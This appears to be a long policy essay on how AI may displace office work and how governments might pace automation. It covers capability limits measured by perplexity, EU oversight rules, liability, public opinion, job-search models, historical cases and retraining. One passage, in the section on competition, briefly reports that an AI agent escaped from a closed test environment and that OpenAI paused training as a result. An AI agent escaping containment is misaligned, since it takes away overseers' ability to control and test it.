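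On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for penalties.

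OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model predicts four words in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

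*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A cap on compute wouldn't capture those gains, but perplexity would reflect any that improved prediction.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure perplexity after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, they reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. A company at the limit could therefore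 put more effort into reinforcement learning without changing its model's measured perplexity.

A cap on perplexity might slow AI progress but would be unlikely to stop it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. At that rate, a cap would still leave a rise of about 5 points a year in an index that normally rises by 10. Ivanov doubts that the estimate carries over to the leading companies, which would have a strong incentive under a cap to find other ways to improve their models.

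Even a perfect measure would do little to protect office workers, because a machine can replace a person if it matches her at the job and costs less. OpenAI's limits might block large numbers of AI systems with genius-level ability while allowing large numbers that can do clerical work competently.

### Rules for particular jobs

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or grades exams. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Employers and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

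Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

Once Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it will not reserve the work for people. A bank will be able to let AI assess every loan application as long as a competent person can intervene. Most bookkeeping, programming and contract drafting is not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 will not cover it.

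The EU's data protection law is stricter about decisions. Since 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to purely automated ones that seriously affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in the SCHUFA case of December 2023, when it ruled that a computed credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

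Some American states reserve particular work for licensed professionals. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but they may not use it to communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a general chatbot that someone consults about a divorce may well be exempt. If that person uses the chatbot instead of hiring a therapist, AI has legally replaced some of a therapist's work.

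California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and AI may not make that decision alone.

A required human decision can still become a formality. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed denials of claims flagged by an algorithm, rejecting more than 300,000 in two months and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's portrayal of its process. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, well under one full-time job over two months. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, Cigna would have needed about 70 of them working full time. A legal duty to have doctors review denials could therefore preserve 70 jobs or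 less than one, depending on what counts as a review.

Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate. The experiments with consultants and radiologists point the same way. To preserve much human work, a law would have to regulate how people review the machine's decisions, for example by limiting how many cases one reviewer may approve in a day.

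Unions can negotiate stricter limits than most laws impose. After a three-day strike in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association won a six-year contract for dockworkers at US ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The contract, which runs until September 30, 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without any human interaction. It allows partly automated equipment if employers and the union agree on staffing.

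The dockworkers had unusual power because ships cannot easily avoid a whole coast, and a strike quickly hurts the rest of the economy. Few office workers have such power, since only about 6% of US private-sector employees belong to a union and companies can often send office work abroad. The dockworkers' contract shows that workers can stop full automation for several years, but it is a poor guide to what accountants or programmers could achieve.

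### Who pays for mistakes

Liability can restrict the use of AI without a ban. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but an airline could owe far more if its chatbot gave many passengers the same wrong answer.

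Making firms pay for all the damage doesn't necessarily save jobs. In the earlier example, a person does the task for 200 and the machine does it for 110, including checks, so even a fully liable firm would replace the person.

Suppose each check costs 250 instead of 100. The machine costs 260 with checks. Without them, it costs a fully liable firm 210, including damage, so the firm keeps the person. A firm that bears only a quarter of the damage pays 60 for the unchecked machine and replaces her. Liability therefore protects jobs mainly where mistakes are costly and hard to catch. This protection weakens as AI improves. If the machine made a mistake in one task out of 100 instead of one in 20, the average damage would drop from 200 to 40, and even a fully liable firm would choose the unchecked machine, at a total cost of 50.

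In the EU, new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. The rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help a client who lost money because of a bad forecast. In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

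Insurers also influence what firms are willing to automate. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording from the company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A small firm that could not survive a large uninsured claim may therefore keep a person in charge even if the law does not require it.

### What the public wants

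Most Americans would like AI to slow down. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. Transformer's poll, which Hashim and colleagues summarise, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Agreement across parties makes regulation more likely, since politicians from either side can support it without angering their own voters.

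But people can want slower development and still use AI when it saves them money or time. More than half of American employees already use it at work at least occasionally. The polls also measure opinions about the pace of development, and people who want it slowed may not oppose AI in any particular job.

For *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults about automating 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI available at the time. When the researchers described AI as better and cheaper than people, support rose to 58% of occupations. For 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, respondents found automation morally repugnant however well the AI performed.

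Much of the opposition may therefore fade as AI improves, which is what Susskind suspected would happen to the moral limits on automation. But these answers are hypothetical, and it is easier to support automating claims adjusters' work in a survey than after your sister has lost her job as one.

### Pressure to keep or remove the limits

Workers who stand to lose their jobs have a political advantage over the customers who stand to gain, as the economist Mancur Olson argued about organised interests in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The 100 tax advisers in the earlier example together handled 400 cases a week at $1,000 each, which brought in $200,000 per adviser over 50 working weeks. If AI handled every case for $25, clients would save $19.5 million a year, but only $975 each. An adviser therefore has good reason to spend months campaigning for a law that requires a human adviser,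 while few clients would spend even an evening opposing it.

Occupational licensing boards can also restrict the use of AI. About one in five American workers holds an occupational licence, and members of the licensed profession often sit on the boards that make the rules. Their reason for restricting AI could be to protect patients or clients, to protect practitioners' incomes, or both, and outsiders often can't tell which.

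Such rules can last for generations. New Jersey has prohibited drivers from pumping their own fuel since 1949, although nearly every other state allows it. Oregon had a similar law from 1951 and did not allow self-service statewide until 2023. Both laws preserved attendants' jobs even though the technology for self-service is simple.

Limits on AI are easier to maintain where a worker has to be present or where a court, hospital or government office will accept only a licensed person's signature. A fuel station has to be near the New Jersey drivers it serves, but an accounting firm can serve clients from another country. If Illinois required a human to prepare every tax return, a foreign company could still prepare returns with AI and sell them online, and the state could punish a local firm much more easily than a foreign one. Companies could also move their back offices to places with looser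 rules.

Competition discourages both AI companies and governments from restricting AI. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI described the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost" and wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The analysis firm Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American restrictions could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

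The pause is evidence for both sides. A company gave up some of its lead for safety, which it would not have done if competition determined everything. But the pause was temporary, and competitors gained from it. The US government also withdrew two of the country's best models in June, despite rivalry, because officials considered the danger serious enough. Governments seem willing to give up some competitiveness to prevent cyberattacks. It is much less certain that they would do so to protect office jobs, especially if cheaper legal, medical and financial services benefit most voters.

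### How fast to allow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), models how fast a government should allow industries to adopt a more productive technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, some industries can't easily switch back if it does. Society learns about the danger over time, and each year without a disaster is a reason to worry less. They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up.

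As a simplified example, suppose there is a 20% chance that AI has a serious hidden danger and that, if it does, the harm has a 25% chance of appearing each year. The chance that the danger exists falls to 9.5% after three years without harm and to 4.3% after six. Every industry gains 10 by adopting AI, but some lose more than others if the danger is real.

| Loss if the danger is real | Adopt once the chance of danger is below | When that happens |
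|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | Immediately |
| 100 | 10% | After 3 years |
| 200 | 5% | After 6 years |

Left alone, firms would adopt too fast, because they don't bear all of the damage. If a firm in the middle row bore only a quarter of the loss, it would count a loss of 25 instead of 100 and adopt immediately. One rule for every industry would not fully solve this, because the right adoption date differs by industry. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

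The example assumes that people will learn of the danger with time, whether or not anyone uses AI. Joshua Gans (2024) questions this assumption in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people can discover the danger only by using AI, they learn nothing from waiting six years, and the chance of danger is still 20% at the end. Gans finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, because harms are discovered sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible.

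Learning from tests before deployment and learning from deployment itself probably both matter. Laboratory tests can show that a model helps hackers, which is a reason to wait for the results before release. But they can't show what happens to a profession when AI does most of its work, which a government could learn about by allowing full automation in some places first. American states are already doing something similar by accident, since Illinois restricts AI therapy and many other states do not.

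How well Gans's argument applies to jobs depends on whether job cuts can be reversed. A hospital that finds a flaw in its diagnostic software can switch it off the same day. But if it dismissed its radiologists five years earlier and nobody has trained new ones since, it has no one to read the scans.

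## How fast workers and institutions can adjust

To pace automation to suit workers, a government would need to know how quickly people who lose their jobs find new ones and what the new jobs pay. Korinek worries that AI may leave only a few years for changes that used to take decades. After earlier changes, many displaced workers found another job fairly soon, but many still earned less ten years later.

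### How many people would be out of work

Suppose machines displace a share d of employed people each year, and people who are out of work find jobs at a rate r, so that a search takes 1/r years on average. The number out of work stops growing once as many people find jobs as lose them:

d × (1 − u) = r × u

Here u is the share of workers who are out of work for this reason. Solving for u gives:

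u = d / (d + r)

If machines displace 2% of workers a year and displaced workers take half a year to find new jobs, the share out of work because of displacement settles at about 1%. If machines displace 10% a year and finding a new job takes two years, the share settles at about 17%. This would be in addition to ordinary unemployment. For comparison, US unemployment from all causes peaked at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis.

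Either change alone would do less harm. If machines displace 10% of workers a year and job searches take six months, about 5% of workers are out of work. If they displace 2% a year and searches take two years, about 4% are. By the same formula, a society that will accept no more than 5% of workers being out of work because of machines can absorb about 10% displacement a year when searches take six months, but only 2.6% when they take two years.

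The model treats r as fixed, although a search takes longer when many others are looking for the same jobs. It also leaves out school-leavers, retirees and people who give up looking, and assumes that displacement continues at the same pace forever. In the severe case, the share out of work would be about 7.5% after one year and 14% after three, so a short burst of automation would leave fewer people out of work than the final figure suggests. The biggest omission is pay, so a programmer who takes a lower-paid job as a waiter counts as fully adjusted.

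### Telephone operators

The history of telephone operators provides a way to estimate r, because their work disappeared on a known date in each city. Before dial telephones, women at switchboards connected local calls by hand. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 1920 to 1940, when AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, mechanised exchanges serving more than half of the network. After a city switched to dialling, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The change eliminated about 2% of jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired almost all its operators.

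Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government report on 78 operators who had lost their jobs in this way. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries. If the other 27 were all still looking, r was about 1, so an average search took about a year. Many of the women who found work earned less than before.

The effects lasted longest for older operators. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that had not switched. Operators who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

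Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses, and most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Keynes was counting on people to find new uses for labour in this way. But Feigenbaum and Gross find that this process was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

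### Pay after losing a job

Losing a job costs workers much more when many other people are also looking for work. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter measured the long-run cost to American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8%.

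Most of the earnings that workers lose after losing a job are lost through lower hourly pay. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury) found that the hourly wages of people who lost their jobs in the recession that began in 2007 dropped at once and recovered "sluggishly at best". *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the decline in earnings after job loss to new technology. Employers hiring in a worker's old occupation ask for skills the worker doesn't have, so the worker moves to a lower-paid occupation where her old skills are still useful.

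The average worker loses less when an occupation declines slowly. According to *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, people whose occupations shrank lost on average about 2% to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013 compared with similar workers. The lowest earners in each occupation lost considerably more. The averages include people who kept their jobs, so they understate the losses of those who didn't.

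After Chinese imports surged in the 2000s, many American places recovered but their former factory workers mostly did not. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that the areas of the United States most exposed to these imports eventually added more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. But young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs took nearly all of the new positions. Few former factory workers changed sector, and most stayed in the workforce without recovering their lost earnings. The share of people in these areas with jobs was still depressed in 2019, and Autor and colleagues call the adjustment "generational".

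*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2023) estimates that American workers in industries hit by Chinese competition moved to unaffected work at a rate of 1.8% a year. The rate was 2.7% for people in routine jobs such as clerical and production work, whose pay had grown 16% less than that of comparable workers by 2007. At 1.8% a year, half of the workers move in about 39 years, and at 2.7%, in about 26. If careers last 40 years, 2.5% of workers retire each year, so people left these jobs about as fast by retiring as by moving to unaffected work.

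Lehr and Restrepo chose the rates that made their model reproduce the observed losses in pay. They did not count actual moves, so the figures depend on the model being roughly right. The rates also measure something different from r, because someone who stays in a shrinking trade at lower pay has a job but, in their model, has not yet adjusted.

### British workers during industrialisation

Wages across a whole economy can also lag behind technology. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

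| Period | Yearly growth of output per worker | Yearly growth of real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce. The return on capital rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% in the middle of the 19th, and profits' share of income doubled. Owners reinvested much of their profits, and once the capital stock had caught up with the technology, wages grew along with output. Korinek and Suh's model has a similar race between capital and automation.

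In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) disputes part of this account. In newer data, the purchasing power of workers' pay still grew more slowly than output per worker, but labour's share of national income changed little. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when Crafts measured them against the prices of what workers produced instead of what they bought, so a weaver's pay might buy more cloth every year but hardly any more bread. Crafts adds that productivity grew only modestly, so the period isn't a precedent for fast, labour-saving technology. In both accounts, workers waited decades for much of the benefit, but we can't tell from either whether faster technology would shorten the wait.

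### Would office workers adjust faster?

Office workers have some advantages over the factory workers of the 2000s. Chinese competition hit towns that depended on industries such as furniture and textiles, and few people moved away. Accountants and programmers live in almost every city, and some can work for an employer hundreds of miles away. Many have general skills, and AI could help them learn a new occupation. If AI also made the economy grow faster, employers in other fields would have more reason to hire.

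The main disadvantage is that AI could affect many occupations at once. Telephone operators could become typists because the machine that connected calls couldn't type. Suppose an economy has ten occupations with 100,000 workers each. If one occupation sheds a fifth of its workers, the other nine have to grow by only 2.2% to absorb them. If five occupations each shed a fifth at the same time, the other five have to grow by 20%. Every job search would then take longer, so r would fall just as d rose.

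AI may also leave less time to prepare than earlier automation did. Inventors had developed mechanical telephone switching by the 1880s, but AT&T took nearly a century to finish automating telephone operators' work. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) attributes this partly to how closely that work was tied to almost everything else the company did. AI agents face fewer technical obstacles of this kind.

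Even technology that complements workers can hurt the people already in an occupation. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in *Technology and Labor Displacement* that such technology raised employment and total pay in the occupations it affected, but that earnings tended to grow more slowly for older and highly paid workers. An experienced analyst may have the most to lose when everyone has to learn new methods, because she knows the old ones so well.

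Schools adjust slowly because courses take years. Students who finished a four-year degree in the summer of 2026 chose their subject before ChatGPT appeared. AI's abilities may also change a lot before someone starting a two-year retraining course finishes it.

Welfare systems have so far replaced little of the income that workers lost. Lehr and Restrepo cite estimates that US government payments rose by about 10 cents for every dollar of pay lost to Chinese imports or industrial robots. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, provided less than one cent for each dollar lost to Chinese imports. Officials had to certify which workers trade had displaced, and doing so was expensive and error-prone.

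If AI takes over only a few office occupations, the workers in them will probably adjust faster than factory workers did after 2000. If it takes over most office work within a few years, they will probably adjust more slowly, because the jobs they would normally move into will be disappearing too.

### When slowing automation is worth its cost

Lehr and Restrepo ask whether a government should slow automation when workers take this long to move. In their model, machines take over certain jobs and become steadily cheaper. Pay in those jobs falls with the cost of the machines, while everyone else's pay rises. A fixed share of the affected workers moves to other work each year, and in the long run everybody is better off.

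One proposal is a temporary tax on the machines. If a machine can do a clerk's work for $80 a day and this limits her pay to $80, a 10% tax on the machine would let clerks who still have jobs earn up to $88. The government can return the revenue to the public. A small tax wastes little because it only stops firms from using machines that were barely cheaper than people.

Slowing technological progress would be a worse way to help than a tax. If the machine cost $88 because engineers had made less progress, clerks would gain the same $8, but firms would spend the extra money on a less efficient machine and the government would collect nothing. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that even without a tax, overall welfare would have been 0.2% lower if the technology that automated routine jobs had advanced at half the speed. In their model, faster progress always helps when the best possible tax is in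 place, because the government can use the tax to slow adoption as much as it likes.

Leaving out effects on other people's pay, their formula for the best tax is:

tax rate = (affected workers' pay / spending on machines) × extra value of a dollar to them × fall in their wage

The best tax rate on machines is the affected workers' total pay divided by firms' spending on machines, multiplied by the extra value of a dollar to these workers and by the percentage their wage falls when firms use 1% more machines. Suppose the workers still in affected jobs earn $200 billion a year and firms spend $100 billion on machines. If a dollar is worth 25% more to these workers than to the average person, and 1% more machines lower their wage by 0.2%, the best tax is 2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 10%. Once these workers' total pay has halved and spending on machines has doubled, the formula gives 2.5%. The tax falls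 to zero when no workers are left in the affected jobs.

Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automating routine jobs would have been roughly 10% in the late 1980s, falling to about 4% by 2020 in their fastest phase-out. Without the tax, affected workers lost welfare equivalent to a 6% to 8% cut in lifetime consumption. The tax would have limited this loss to less than 2%, while reducing other workers' 7.5% gain by only one or two percentage points. If people can save, the best policy keeps the machines out almost entirely for about six years to give them time to prepare. This delay would be especially useful in the abrupt transitions that Restrepo describes, where pay drops suddenly.

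Slowing a change has little value if workers can move quickly. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years after 1990, and about 3% of the affected workers moved to other industries each year. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a quarter of the original tariffs should still have been in place ten years later. The rapid cut would have been right only if about 20% of workers had moved each year. A tax can also discourage workers from moving by making it less painful to stay, in which case the government should phase it out sooner.

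Beraja and Zorzi make a stronger case for slowing automation in *Inefficient Automation*. In their model, firms automate too much because they value future gains differently from the workers whom automation harms. They find that a government should slow automation for the sake of efficiency, even if it doesn't care about inequality, and that automating at the best speed would raise welfare by 4%.

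All of this assumes that displaced workers can move into jobs that AI doesn't affect. If AI could do every kind of work, there would be no such jobs, though a temporary tax would still give workers time to save or retire. Lehr and Restrepo also prefer taxing machines to expanding welfare because general programmes reach many people whom machines haven't harmed. That argument is weaker if AI disrupts half of all occupations, since far more of the money would then go to people who need it.

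### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups how AI would affect the US economy: 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

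Respondents estimated how likely each of three scenarios was for the end of 2030, and then forecast the economy in each. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not firms use it. An ability counts only if AI is typically as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay.

| Scenario | AI at the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
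|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper; robots can do most housework and factory work | 14% | 3.3% |

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the economy to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the long-run decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mostly to causes such as an ageing population. The AI experts expect growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model after full automation.

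The economists also expect unemployment of 6% in 2030 in the rapid scenario, compared with 5% in their overall forecast. Combining the medians for unemployment and participation gives a rough estimate that 4% fewer people would have jobs. The flow model gives about the same result if machines displace 4% of workers a year and the average job search takes a year. The economists are therefore predicting either that firms will be slow to use very capable AI or that most displaced workers will find other jobs. In their written explanations, they often mention the decades it took for electricity, cars and computers to raise productivity, and limits on energy, chips and data centres.

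These medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full range of forecasts, they found about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050 under the rapid scenario. The medians also depend on how the researchers weighted the answers. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location lowered the median for participation in 2050 from 58% to 55%.

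Karger and colleagues found that forecasters disagree more about AI's economic effects than about how fast it will improve. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of the July statement, had argued that they mainly disagree about the speed of improvement. In the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario accounts for 16% of the total variation, while disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for only 0.3%. Most of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. For participation in 2050, the two shares are 40% and 0.2%.

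This finding may overstate how much respondents disagree about AI's economic effects. Two respondents who both imagine "rapid" progress may have very different machines in mind, since the scenario has no upper limit and combines thinking with robotics. Any resulting difference in their forecasts would appear in the survey as disagreement about economic effects. Still, the written explanations suggest that most respondents understood the scenarios in similar ways.

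AI has changed a great deal since the survey closed in February. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. That description was out of date for mathematics by October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. In the rapid scenario, AI systems compress years of research into months or days. Axiom Math's agents did something close to this when they formalised a 15,000-page proof in 24 days, although the company's staff directed them and people had already found the proof.

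AI is much further from the rapid scenario in ordinary paid work. In July, Fable 5 still failed on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon in February was a little over an hour, far short of the five-day jobs in the moderate scenario. Progress in mathematics is also weak evidence of whether robots will be able to fix the plumbing by 2030.

On this evidence, the 39% probability the economists gave slow progress looks too high, but correcting it would hardly change their growth forecast. Lowering the probability of the slow scenario to 10% and raising that of the rapid one to 40% would increase the probability-weighted average of their median forecasts from about 2.5% a year to 2.8%. Respondents to a related survey in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

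## What adjustment would require

Someone who has lost her job to a machine but could do another job needs money while she looks for one, and perhaps training. If machines can do every job she could learn, training won't help, and she needs an income that doesn't depend on working. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats these two cases separately. In one of its scenarios for the next 30 years, AI destroys jobs but new ones appear, and US unemployment ends up 1 percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been. In another, unemployment rises by 2 points, labour force participation falls by 4 points, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households.

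Both scenarios would begin with layoffs, so a government could not tell at first which one it was in. Dynan and colleagues therefore think policies that help in several scenarios would be especially valuable.

### Income between jobs

Unemployment insurance generally pays a laid-off American about half her former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It pays whatever the reason for the layoff, so nobody has to decide whether AI caused it. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours expanding it rather than creating something new, because every state already runs an unemployment insurance programme.

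The main weakness of unemployment insurance is that payments stop after six months. If job searches take a year on average, as the telephone operators' record suggests, and the chance of finding work is the same every week, about 61% of people will still be looking when their benefits end. If searches average two years, 78% will. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the system was never meant for large, prolonged disruptions.

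Longer unemployment benefits have a drawback, because people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out. But this matters less when jobs are scarce. If ten people want the same opening and one of them searches harder, she may get it, but the other nine are still out of work. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that the best level of benefits is higher when jobs are scarce.

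Unemployment insurance also ends when someone takes a job, even a badly paid one, yet most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower hourly pay. Wage insurance replaces part of that lost pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which has accepted no newly displaced workers since mid-2022, paid people aged 50 or over up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 could receive an extra $5,000 a year.

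In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people just above and just below the age cutoff for wage insurance. Those who qualified were more likely to be working soon after losing their jobs and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. The programme paid for itself even under conservative assumptions. This is strong evidence that wage insurance helped workers in their fifties who could find jobs, but it doesn't create jobs where there are none.

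### Retraining and licences

The evidence on retraining is more mixed. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examined 1.9 million periods of training that the US government funded between 2012 and 2024, and compared the trainees with similar people who had received only help with their job search. It found that training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from moving to less exposed occupations.

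A Google DeepMind paper, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), reaches a gloomier conclusion about the same federal programme. In more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023, participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Their pay often rose, but perhaps only because they had joined after a period of unusually low earnings.

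The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The larger one measures exposure by how routine the work is, which is a poor guide to what current AI can do, and most of its 23 million records probably belong to people who never took an occupational course. The smaller study is better evidence on training itself because it has the better comparison group. The larger one suggests that the programme as a whole moves few people out of exposed work.

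The design of training programmes also matters. Dynan and colleagues cite a review by Katz and co-authors, who found large and lasting gains from programmes that screen applicants, train them for industries that are hiring locally and support them along the way. They also cite a study in which the earnings gains from trade-related training had faded after ten years, possibly because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

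AI could make the gains from retraining fade much sooner. Suppose a course costs $50,000 and raises earnings by $12,000 a year. It pays for itself in a little over four years, not counting the pay lost while studying. If AI takes over the new occupation after three years, the gain is only $36,000. Short courses are therefore safer than long ones when nobody knows which occupations will last.

Displaced workers may also need a government licence for their new occupation. R Street, a free-market think tank, says 25% of American workers needed one in 2020, up from 5% in 1960, and wants states to abolish or loosen the requirements. It cites research on industrial robots which found that lighter licensing could offset more than 90% of the harm automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. That finding concerns robots and income mobility, so it may not apply to job losses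 from AI.

Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work* recommends licences and minimum staffing levels to protect human work in fields such as teaching and care. A licence may stop a school from replacing a teacher with software, but it may also stop a displaced bookkeeper from becoming a teacher. A state could avoid some of this conflict by reserving the work for people and making the licence quick and cheap to get.

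### What economists and the public support

Karger and colleagues asked respondents about six policies. The table's last column shows how the median economist expected each policy to change labour force participation in 2030, in percentage points. Where there are two numbers, they are for the pace of AI progress that the economists expected and for the rapid scenario.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on participation |
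|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 to +1 |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months, plus wage insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 |
| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure | 55.8% | 44.6% | 0 |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 |
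| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 to +2 |

The economists expected retraining to add 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth, and the AI spending to add slightly more. They expected basic income, better unemployment benefits and the electricity tax to have no effect on growth.

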